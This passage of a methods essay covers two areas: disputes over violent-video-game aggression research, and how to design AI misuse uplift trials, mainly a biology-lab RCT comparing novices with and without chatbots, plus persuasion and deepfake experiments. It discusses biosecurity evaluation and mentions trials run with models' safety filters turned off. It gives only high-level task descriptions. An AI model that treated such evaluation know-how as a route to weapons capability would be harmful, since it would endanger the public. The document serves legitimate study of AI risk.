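Longitudinal studies, which question the same people at least twice, deal with part of this problem by testing whether playing violent games predicts later aggression among children who were equally aggressive at the start. In 2018, Prescott, Sargent and Hull pooled 24 such studies of more than 17,000 young people and found an effect of about 0.08 after adjusting for earlier aggression and other factors. They considered it small but real. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist and long-standing critic of this research,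 told Scientific American that the effect was so small as to be essentially meaningless and might come from flaws in the studies.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) then did their own analysis in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*. They said the earlier team had missed several studies and reported some effects as larger than the original papers did. Across 28 samples totaling about 21,000 young people, they found a correlation of 0.059. They had registered their plan in advance, including a rule that a correlation under 0.10 would not count as support for a meaningful link.

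They also scored each study on six good practices. The correlation averaged 0.026 in studies that used a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in the rest. In the ten studies with the best scores, it was 0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero. Effects were slightly smaller in longer studies, so the effect did not build up over time.

This is the most useful evidence in the dispute that flexible measurement inflates results, but it comes from comparing studies, not from an experiment. The team had not planned the analysis that produced the ten-study result in advance. Study quality was also confounded with authorship, because only two of the studies had registered their analyses and Ferguson was an author of both. Depending on their side, sceptics can attribute the effects to careless methods or the null results to a like-minded group of researchers.

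#### A study accepted before its results

*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) is a registered report. In this format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish before anyone collects data, so it cannot reject the paper because the result is unexciting. Przybylski and Weinstein recruited 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, each with a parent or other carer. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month and how long they played them. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether the European ratings board had labelled each game violent. The carers rated the teenagers' aggressive behaviour using an established questionnaire, with items such as whether the child often fights or bullies.

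The correlation was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.08 to 0.10. That range excludes 0.21, the figure the study set out to test, but includes the 0.08 that Prescott's team reported. The correlation was 0.08 before Przybylski and Weinstein controlled for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves to be. If violent games make teenagers more aggressive in general, controlling for self-rated aggression would remove some of the effect the study was looking for.

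Przybylski and Weinstein openly described a result they could have published without a fixed plan. Carers' ratings of aggression had a correlation of 0.25 with teenagers' answers to a survey item that asked whether they spent a lot of time playing games. The item was included only to check the main measure of play, but a researcher looking for a headline could have built a paper around the correlation.

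#### Similar numbers, different conclusions

By this point, researchers' estimates differed less than their conclusions. Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*, argued that the conflict arose partly because researchers tended to report only an average effect and whether it was statistically significant. Two teams can find nearly the same average but announce opposite conclusions because only one result is significant. Mathur and VanderWeele compared the full range of effects in the competing meta-analyses and found considerable agreement that the effects were consistently harmful but small.

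A reply, *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, argued that the agreement meant little because the meta-analyses were not equally sound. The objection is reasonable, because if the same flaws push every study's result slightly upwards, the studies will agree and still be wrong. Even so, both camps are arguing about correlations mostly between 0 and 0.1, at least in the longitudinal data.

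The argument has since moved to how researchers should score the games. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) answer two critics, Teng and Bushman, in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. Lacko's team had followed Czech adolescents for two years and found little support for the theory that repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts, and then aggressive acts, more likely. They had scored each participant by the most violent of up to three favourite games. Teng and Bushman preferred a different score and reached a different conclusion. Any choice of score has odd consequences. For example, if violence is rated from 1 to 5, adding up the ratings makes a child who plays three mild games rated 1, 2 and 2 look more exposed than a child who plays one game rated 4. Lacko and colleagues reran their models with several scores and got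 somewhat inconsistent results, though none that consistently supported the theory. This is one side's account, but it shows that the scoring problem with the noise blasts can also affect the measure of exposure to violent games.

### What violent play was compared with

The experiments that Anderson's team pooled mostly compared a violent game with another game. A fair comparison is difficult because a shooting game may also be faster, more competitive or more frustrating than a puzzle game, and frustration can make people hostile even without violence on the screen. Hilgard et al. (2019) therefore examined violence and difficulty separately in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, and found that neither affected aggressive behaviour.

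Many researchers instead run a quick test to check that two commercial games are equally exciting or difficult, and treat an insignificant difference as proof that they match. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05*, point out that both sides of the violent-game debate make this mistake. Researchers who argue that violent games have an effect use insignificant results to show that their games match, and critics use them to show that violence has no effect. The team reanalysed studies that reported no effect and found that some strongly supported that conclusion, some supported it weakly, and a few contained evidence of an effect. Classifying a game as "non-violent" also requires judgement. *On the reproducibility of meta-analyses* notes that Anderson's quality criteria required a control game without considerable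 violence, though researchers disagree about what counts as a violent game.

Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely played video games to spend two months playing the violent Grand Theft Auto V, playing The Sims 3 (a game about running a household), or playing no game. The 77 who finished took tests before the two months, just after, and two months later. The team made four comparisons on each of 52 measures, so they could expect about ten of the 208 results to be significant by chance. After correcting for this, they found no significant change. This is good evidence against a large effect that lasts beyond the play session. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to reliably detect a correlation of 0.1, and its results from adults are weak evidence about teenagers.

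The longitudinal studies and the British survey made a third kind of comparison, between teenagers who played violent games more and those who played them less. The teenagers who played less might have been playing football games, watching violent films or doing homework instead. This is closer to the right baseline for policy, because a teenager without a violent game will do something else with the evening. But the results are much harder to interpret, because the teenagers chose their own activities. By contrast, comparing Unreal Tournament with its tennis-ball version isolates what gore adds to a shooting game, but no parent or regulator is choosing between the two. None of these studies compared a society that has violent games with one that doesn't. Studies that track crime after the release of popular films and games come closer to that comparison, but they have other difficulties.

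### No effect, too small to matter, or not known

A study that finds no significant effect may have shown that the effect is negligible, or the study may have been too small to tell. No study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but researchers can test whether it is too small to matter. They state beforehand the smallest effect that would matter for a decision, called the smallest effect of interest, and compare the whole confidence interval with that threshold. If the interval lies entirely below the threshold, any effect is too small to matter, even if the interval is also above zero and an effect therefore exists. If the interval extends across the threshold, it is not known whether the effect is large enough to matter.

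| Result | Correlation | 95 percent interval | Threshold of 0.10 | Threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drummond and colleagues, all 28 samples | 0.059 | 0.034 to 0.084 | Above zero, too small to matter | Not known |
| Drummond and colleagues, ten best-rated studies | 0.012 | −0.010 to 0.034 | Too small to matter | Too small to matter |
| Przybylski and Weinstein | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 | Borderline | Not known |

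So the verdict depends heavily on the threshold, and there is no agreement about what it should be. One reviewer of the paper by Drummond and colleagues wanted about 0.04, and another wanted about 0.2. The team chose 0.10 partly because it is the conventional cut-off for a "small" effect, and partly because they believe that flaws in this kind of research can easily produce correlations below that. The second reason is better, but it concerns whether an effect is real, not whether a real effect of 0.06 would matter.

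That depends on the harm and on how many people are exposed. Suppose 23 in 1,000 lighter players are aggressive enough to worry their school. If aggression follows a bell curve, and violent games raise everyone's aggression equally, a correlation of 0.10 implies about 36 in 1,000 among heavier players. Even a correlation of 0.059, which accounts for a third of 1 percent of the variation, implies about 30. In a country with a million heavier players, that would be 7,000 more teenagers aggressive enough to worry their school. The calculation assumes that the whole correlation is causal and that a shift in questionnaire answers carries through to the most aggressive children, and nobody has established either. But we can't conclude that the harm is negligible because the correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation, or that it is large because of a risk ratio.

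A threshold also has to apply whether or not a result supports the researcher's theory. Lacko and colleagues accuse their critics of calling an effect meaningful when it supported the critics' theory and dismissing a larger one as small when it did not. Researchers who write down the threshold before seeing the results cannot do this without being noticed.

### What the American Psychological Association concluded

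In 2015 an American Psychological Association (APA) task force and an accompanying resolution linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. The resolution called the link to aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established", as quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*. According to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, many scholars objected because they thought the wording implied conclusive evidence and they found technical faults in the meta-analysis behind it. In 2017 the APA's division for media psychology urged politicians and journalists to stop connecting games with serious real-world aggression.

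The APA's 2020 revision of its resolution kept the claim of a small, reliable association between violent games and aggressive outcomes, such as yelling and pushing. It also stated that there was not enough evidence of a causal link to violent behaviour, and warned against blaming violence on games. The two resolutions differ more in emphasis than in substance. Both accept the findings on aggression, the proxy, but do not extend them to violence, the harm that most worried the public. By 2020, politicians had spent years citing the research in debates about school shootings, and the US Supreme Court had found it too weak to justify a ban on sales to minors.

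### A checklist for AI studies

Przybylski and Weinstein suggested in 2019 that researchers should judge the effects of newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, against thresholds fixed in advance. Studies of AI misuse, like those of violent games, have to rely on proxies. Four precautions would avoid much of what went wrong in the research on games.

1. **One scoring rule.** If volunteers write an attack plan with or without a chatbot, graders could count the correct steps, look for a fatal error, rate the whole plan or time the work. The team should choose one main score, justify it and report the others as secondary. It should also prefer a measure that others have used. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) lament in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* that psychologists use most of their measures only once or twice, which makes results hard to compare.
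2. **Evidence that the proxy predicts the harm.** A study of AI-written scam emails can check whether the messages that raters find convincing are the ones that deceive recipients in a consented test. A study of biological weapons can't make an equivalent check, so its authors should report a gain in knowledge as a gain in knowledge, without attaching a number of deaths to it.
3. **Registration before data collection.** The public plan should name the model and version, the comparison group, the number of participants, the main score and the smallest effect of interest. The sample must be large enough to detect that effect. For a catastrophic harm, the threshold may have to be far lower than a psychologist would choose.
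4. **Publication of null results.** Journals tend to favour studies that find an effect, whereas a company testing its own product may prefer to publish the ones that don't. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A register of every study at the time it starts would at least let outsiders see which results never appeared.

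## Running trials with and without the model

The largest uplift trial in a biology laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether chatbots would help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus. Over eight weeks, 76 novices worked with only the internet, and another 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with models.

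These figures come from only nine people who finished, five without models and four with them, so they are weak evidence that the models were useless. How to interpret them depends on choices that anyone running such a trial has to make.

### Who takes part

The participants stand in for people who might misuse a model, so researchers first have to decide what kind of person to represent. Active Site wanted to represent people with no training who work without expert help. It recruited adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They received hourly pay and a completion bonus.

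Volunteers like these may do better or worse than a real attacker. A student paid by the hour may give up on a frustrating task sooner than someone committed to a cause. But many of these students already knew some biology, and all of them had a fully equipped laboratory. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the two groups similar to each other without making either more like real attackers.

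An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that nobody could manipulate the assignment. Twenty-five people later dropped out or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted them as failures in their original groups. Leaving them out would have made a group that lost its weakest members look better than it was.

### What each group may use

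The baseline depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Active Site's control group could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific databases, but a firewall blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. This gave the trial a pre-AI baseline even though it ran in 2025. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

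Participants could read discussion forums but could not post on them or use email or messaging apps, because help from other people could have blurred the difference between the groups. But a real novice could ask for help on a forum, and if people there can provide what a chatbot would, a trial that bans posting will overstate what the chatbot adds. Researchers could instead allow both groups every realistic source of help except AI, and then give AI to one of them. However, the people answering on forums may use chatbots themselves, so the group without AI could still get its help indirectly.

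The other group could also use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. Turning the filters off lets a trial measure what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed, rather than what it contributes in the form the public gets. In the two early studies by RAND and OpenAI, RAND's participants used public versions and struggled with refusals, while OpenAI supplied research versions with fewer restrictions. A null result with the filters on provides little evidence about what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the filters.

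The available models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for this kind of research, recommends keeping the same model version throughout. Active Site's approach is closer to real life, since an attacker would switch to a better model, but its result reflects the effect of a mixture of models.

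Everyone received four hours of general training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group, so the two groups began with similar skills. The training may not have been enough, since forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to show a chatbot. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

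### The task and the scoring

A safe trial needs a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one. Active Site set five such tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of genetic material. The middle three formed the core sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

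Participants did the tasks as separate exercises and did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. So even completing every task would not have shown that a beginner could make a weapon.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that ran a much smaller trial, suggest how to choose a task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They put safety first. Few people should be able to complete the task without AI, because a model can't add much if most of the control group succeeds. The task should also match a realistic threat, give objective results, and come in segments, so that someone who fails the first part can still attempt the second. The segments matter because, as Active Site's results show, researchers learn very little from the final success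 rate if a task is so hard that almost everyone fails even with a model.

Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder. But researchers can keep whoever judges the results from knowing which group each result came from, a precaution called blinding. At Active Site, participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups. The staff who tested the samples and the analysts who wrote the statistical code did not know which ones came from participants who had a model.

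Blinding mattered because the team changed two rules late. After the laboratory work ended, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because it had supplied participants with too little material. It also replaced its planned statistical test with one that works for very small numbers of successes. Since the team made both changes before learning who was in which group, it could not have chosen them to favour either group. Lowering a threshold can still alter the comparison if one group has more near misses, so results are easier to trust if researchers report them under both thresholds.

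### How many people a trial needs

To choose a sample size, researchers have to guess the success rate in each group. Write p₀ for the expected rate without the model and p₁ for the expected rate with it. For 90 percent power (a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference if it is real) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a test that looks only for improvement, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

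n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 1.282 from the 90 percent power. Active Site's pilot work suggested that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4 percent with them. With those rates, the formula gives 72 people per group. The team calculated about 75 per group and tried to enrol 160 in all to allow for dropouts.

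In a companion study, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) guessed the completion rates before the results were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters were closer than the planners, but they still expected nearly twice as many people to finish without models as actually did, and five times as many to finish with them. Such guesses go wrong partly because the core sequence requires success at three tasks. If the tasks were independent and the true success rate at each was a fifth lower than expected, the rate for all three would be about half the expected rate.

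Because so few people finished, the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Doubling the odds (successes divided by failures) would have raised completion from 6.6 percent to about 12.4 percent. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 17.5 percent. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent with 90 percent power would take about 350 people in each group.

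The result was still informative about large effects. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the models, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 10 points lower to 7 points higher. That excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected, but not a doubling of the completion rate. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. A small reduction seems right, since the completion rates gave little reason to revise a forecast of only a modest gain.

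### What the group with models did better

The main outcome was completing the whole sequence, but the trial also recorded success at each task. With models, 68.8 percent of participants learned to grow cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3 percent without. The probability that a gap at least that large would arise by chance was 5.9 percent, just above the usual limit of 5 percent. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the probability was 2.5 percent. This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because it leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned, and because growing cells was one of several tasks that the team tested without correcting for the number of tests.

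The 2026 guidelines would count neither result as strong evidence, because they require a probability below 0.5 percent for new claims about what AI does. This threshold protects a young field from false alarms, but it requires larger trials. On Active Site's original assumptions, it would have raised the number of participants needed in each group from 72 to 125. It may also be the wrong priority for dangerous abilities, where missing a real effect can do more harm than a false alarm.

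Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a range of plausible effects and uses the data to work out how probable each one is. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. The analysis gave about an 85 percent chance that the models helped at all, though the help was probably modest. The team chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it uses much more of the laboratory data.

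Participants with models also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was larger with models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. But it suggests that the models helped people get started, and some of those people might have finished with more time.

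The guidelines include a template for stating a result in a way that makes it hard to overstate. For Active Site's main outcome, it would read roughly like this: among novices with almost no laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (interval −10 to +7) over eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. Any claim about other people, tasks or models needs further evidence. The template is part of a framework built on five principles, which concern whether the outcome captures the ability of interest, whether AI caused the difference, who else the result applies to, whether the statistics are adequate and whether outsiders can check the work. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

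### How much of the failure was bad advice

Assembling DNA was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models did no better than the other group. Participants first had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and by what method, which they could do at a screen. According to the original analysis, 60 participants with models requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task. The rest seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill, the "tacit knowledge" that people acquire by doing something and can't easily get from text.

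*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, November 2026) challenged this explanation. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded. Twelve of 29 is 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent that the original figures implied.

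The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so those who chose wrongly might have failed anyway, a possibility noted in the reanalysis. The count also covers only participants with models, so it can explain their failures but can't show how much better than the control group they would have done. Still, it makes the 2025 result weak evidence about the models of 2026, because many people failed at a step that a better model can get right. If practical skill had been the whole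 obstacle, better advice would have made little difference.

### Why written tests show more uplift

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. "In silico" means on a computer. Participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, without touching any lab equipment, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had scores from experts without AI on four of the tests, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

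The study was less controlled than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background answered most of the short questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer tasks, usually one each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may overstate how well the novices did. The test format may also partly explain the large ratio. Several of the tests ask for every correct statement in a list, and people who guess will rarely get them all. When the score without AI is close to zero, even a moderate gain produces a large ratio.

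Even so, these weaknesses probably can't explain the whole gap between a fourfold gain and the modest one in the laboratory. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured in any AI safety test and which claims that supports. Zhang's team measured the accuracy of answers, which a person can get right by copying what a model wrote. Someone in a laboratory also has to recognise the right equipment, handle it properly and notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how a technique is done.

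Written tests also supply part of the expertise a real task requires, because a good exam question describes the problem in precise technical language. A beginner with a cloudy flask may not know which details to mention or how to tell that the reply is wrong. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher working alone than the novices did when using them. The novices failed to get the best answer out of the model, or got it and did not use it. A trial of a written task should therefore include the model working alone as a third condition. If the model outperforms the people using it, the measured uplift understates how much it could help someone who simply follows its advice.

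The Los Alamos pilot found some sign of uplift in a real laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the o1 group finished. If o1 made no difference and four of the ten were going to finish anyway, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in o1's favour about 26 percent of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper gives a total of three out of five for the internet group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. The observers also helped people who got stuck, which would have reduced any difference between the groups.

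Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description rather than statistical significance, because people vary too much and samples will always be small. Their own observations support the case for description. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed. But measuring how much harm a model adds requires numbers. A record of ten people can show how a model helps or misleads them, but it can't distinguish a 10 percent gain from a threefold one.

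### Novices or experts

Most trials test novices, partly because they are easier to recruit than experts and more similar to one another. The difference in performance between a researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty may be larger than the difference a chatbot makes to either, and in a small trial such variation can hide the model's effect.

Anthropic has run trials with experts as part of its safety testing. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhD-level training scored about twice as high on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview, experts wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. They earned 64 percent of the available points with a model and 37 percent without, a statistically significant difference, but the judges did not consider even the best plans fully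 workable. OpenAI's 2024 study of 50 experts and 50 students provides weak evidence that experts may benefit more. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Those who want more trials with experts argue that experts will be the first to benefit. Experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one, so a model may help them do something dangerous long before it can help a beginner do the same. Regulators who wait for a trial in which novices succeed will learn of the danger late. Past cases also suggest that experts are a real threat. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

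The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if given the means. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 people with a biology PhD. Experts would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger. This example assumes that experts are as likely as everyone else to want to kill on a large scale, which is only a guess and doesn't fit the historical cases well. It also ignores everyone in between, such as people with an undergraduate degree in biology who have become very good at using AI.

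The two positions are compatible because trials with experts give an earlier warning, while trials with novices show whether the number of capable people is about to grow enormously. A crossover design would make trials with experts more practical. Each expert does one task with the model and another without it, in random order, and researchers compare that person's two results. The tasks must be equally hard, and what people learn from the first must not help them much with the second. The published trials with experts all seem to have used written tasks, so it isn't known how much of the experts' advantage would carry over to a laboratory.

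### Why people cannot judge their own uplift

Asking people whether a model helped them doesn't work as a substitute for a trial, although it would be much cheaper. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks they needed to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 percent longer), yet the developers believed that AI had made them faster (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026).

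The participants in Active Site's trial were no better at judging how much a model helps. Between the second week and the eighth, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that theirs did. A survey of people who had only heard about chatbots would have suggested a greater risk than a survey of people who had used one for two months.

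Self-reports can also mislead because people do different things once they have AI. In May 2026, METR published a survey in which 349 technical workers typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and it gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. In a separate note, METR distinguished between uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of what they produce. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten. If she would never have spent ten hours on it, she hasn't saved nine hours. Similarly, a fraudster may use a model for schemes he would not have tried without it, and a trial with a fixed task won't measure this.

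### The loss of AI-free control groups

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether the slowdown had persisted. In February 2026, it reported that developers' reluctance to work without AI had caused problems for the trial. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, which made it hard to tell how long any task had taken.

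The results suggested that AI now saved time. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones for which AI helped most, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

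Misuse trials face the same difficulty. Active Site's control group had to do without AI for 20 hours a week, which was a reasonable request of novices in 2025. As more people come to depend on chatbots for everyday research, those who agree to give them up will be less typical. Control groups may also perform worse than people did before chatbots existed, because they have lost the habit of searching without them. In that case, even a perfect firewall would not give researchers a true pre-AI baseline.

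A trial can avoid making anyone work without AI by giving every participant a model and varying which one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI.

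However, the 1.8 is measured against a post-AI baseline, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI. Researchers could try to chain such comparisons together, multiplying the gain from each model to the next. But each comparison adds its own error, the task and the participants would have to stay comparable throughout, and at least one comparison would have to include people without AI. Trials run now with AI-free control groups are valuable partly because they may be much harder to run in a few years.

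### Results that age before publication

Active Site's participants left the laboratory in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, which is quick for a trial of this kind. Planning, running and publishing a randomised trial can take two years or more, as the Center for Global Development notes, and by then the model may no longer be available. A developer that wants to release a model within weeks can't wait for an eight-week experiment and its analysis.

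GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which summarises Righetti's advice, therefore proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months. Their purpose would be to check whether the quick written tests that developers use before a release predict what people can do in a laboratory, not to decide whether to release a particular model. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, especially on the operational side, rather than of money.

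Researchers can also reuse the trials they have already run. The transcripts from 2025 contain questions that beginners actually asked, and anyone with access to them could put the same questions to each new model and grade the replies. This takes days instead of months, though it would not show whether beginners would follow the better advice. A new laboratory trial would also be easier to plan than the first one, because researchers have now measured the completion rate without AI. With that rate at 6.6 percent, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 15 percentage points with 90 percent power.

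## Comparing AI-made content with existing content

In the laboratory trials, researchers randomly assign the people who use a model. To study propaganda, faked videos and political persuasion, they randomly assign audience members instead, because this material does harm by influencing the people who see it. They show one group AI-made material, another group existing material of the same kind, and a third group nothing relevant, then compare what the groups believe.

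An experiment with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, shows why the middle group matters. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with articles from real propaganda campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the results for 8,221 participants. Compared with reading neither kind, reading the AI articles moved opinion 21.2 percentage points towards the propagandists' claims, and reading the real propaganda moved it 23 points. Per article, then, GPT-3 added nothing to what propagandists could already do. When a person improved the prompts and picked the best articles, the AI versions did as well as the real propaganda or better.

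The comparison still needs a control group that sees no propaganda. If neither the AI-made nor the existing propaganda had persuaded anyone, the two would have tied. Without a control group, nobody could have told whether AI matched effective propaganda or the experiment couldn't detect persuasion.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as existing material. Ben Tappin, who has worked on several persuasion experiments, reviews the options in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A chatbot has a large persuasive effect compared with no message and a smaller one compared with a written message. The evidence is mixed on whether it persuades people more than a video advertisement does. A political campaign's chatbot should be compared with whatever the campaign would otherwise have sent to the same people, which may be nothing.

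### Faked video against the same lie in text

A deepfake is a video or recording in which AI has altered or invented someone's face, body or voice. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested whether video makes a lie more believable. They made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and ran two experiments in autumn 2020 on a representative sample of 5,724 Americans.

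In one experiment, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra. The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44 percent of those who heard it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advertisement did.

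If the six groups were roughly equal in size, the difference between video and text has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for the deepfakes of 2020, but it can't rule out a small one. Video generators have also improved greatly since then.

In the other experiment, the same people watched eight news clips and tried to pick out the fakes. Only 21 percent identified a short fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. People were less likely to believe clips of more sensational events. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found something similar outside the laboratory. Most deepfakes in that campaign came from obscure accounts and reached few people, but the paper warns that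 plausible ones can gain traction when political tension is high. An average over all deepfakes would hide the effect of the few that do.

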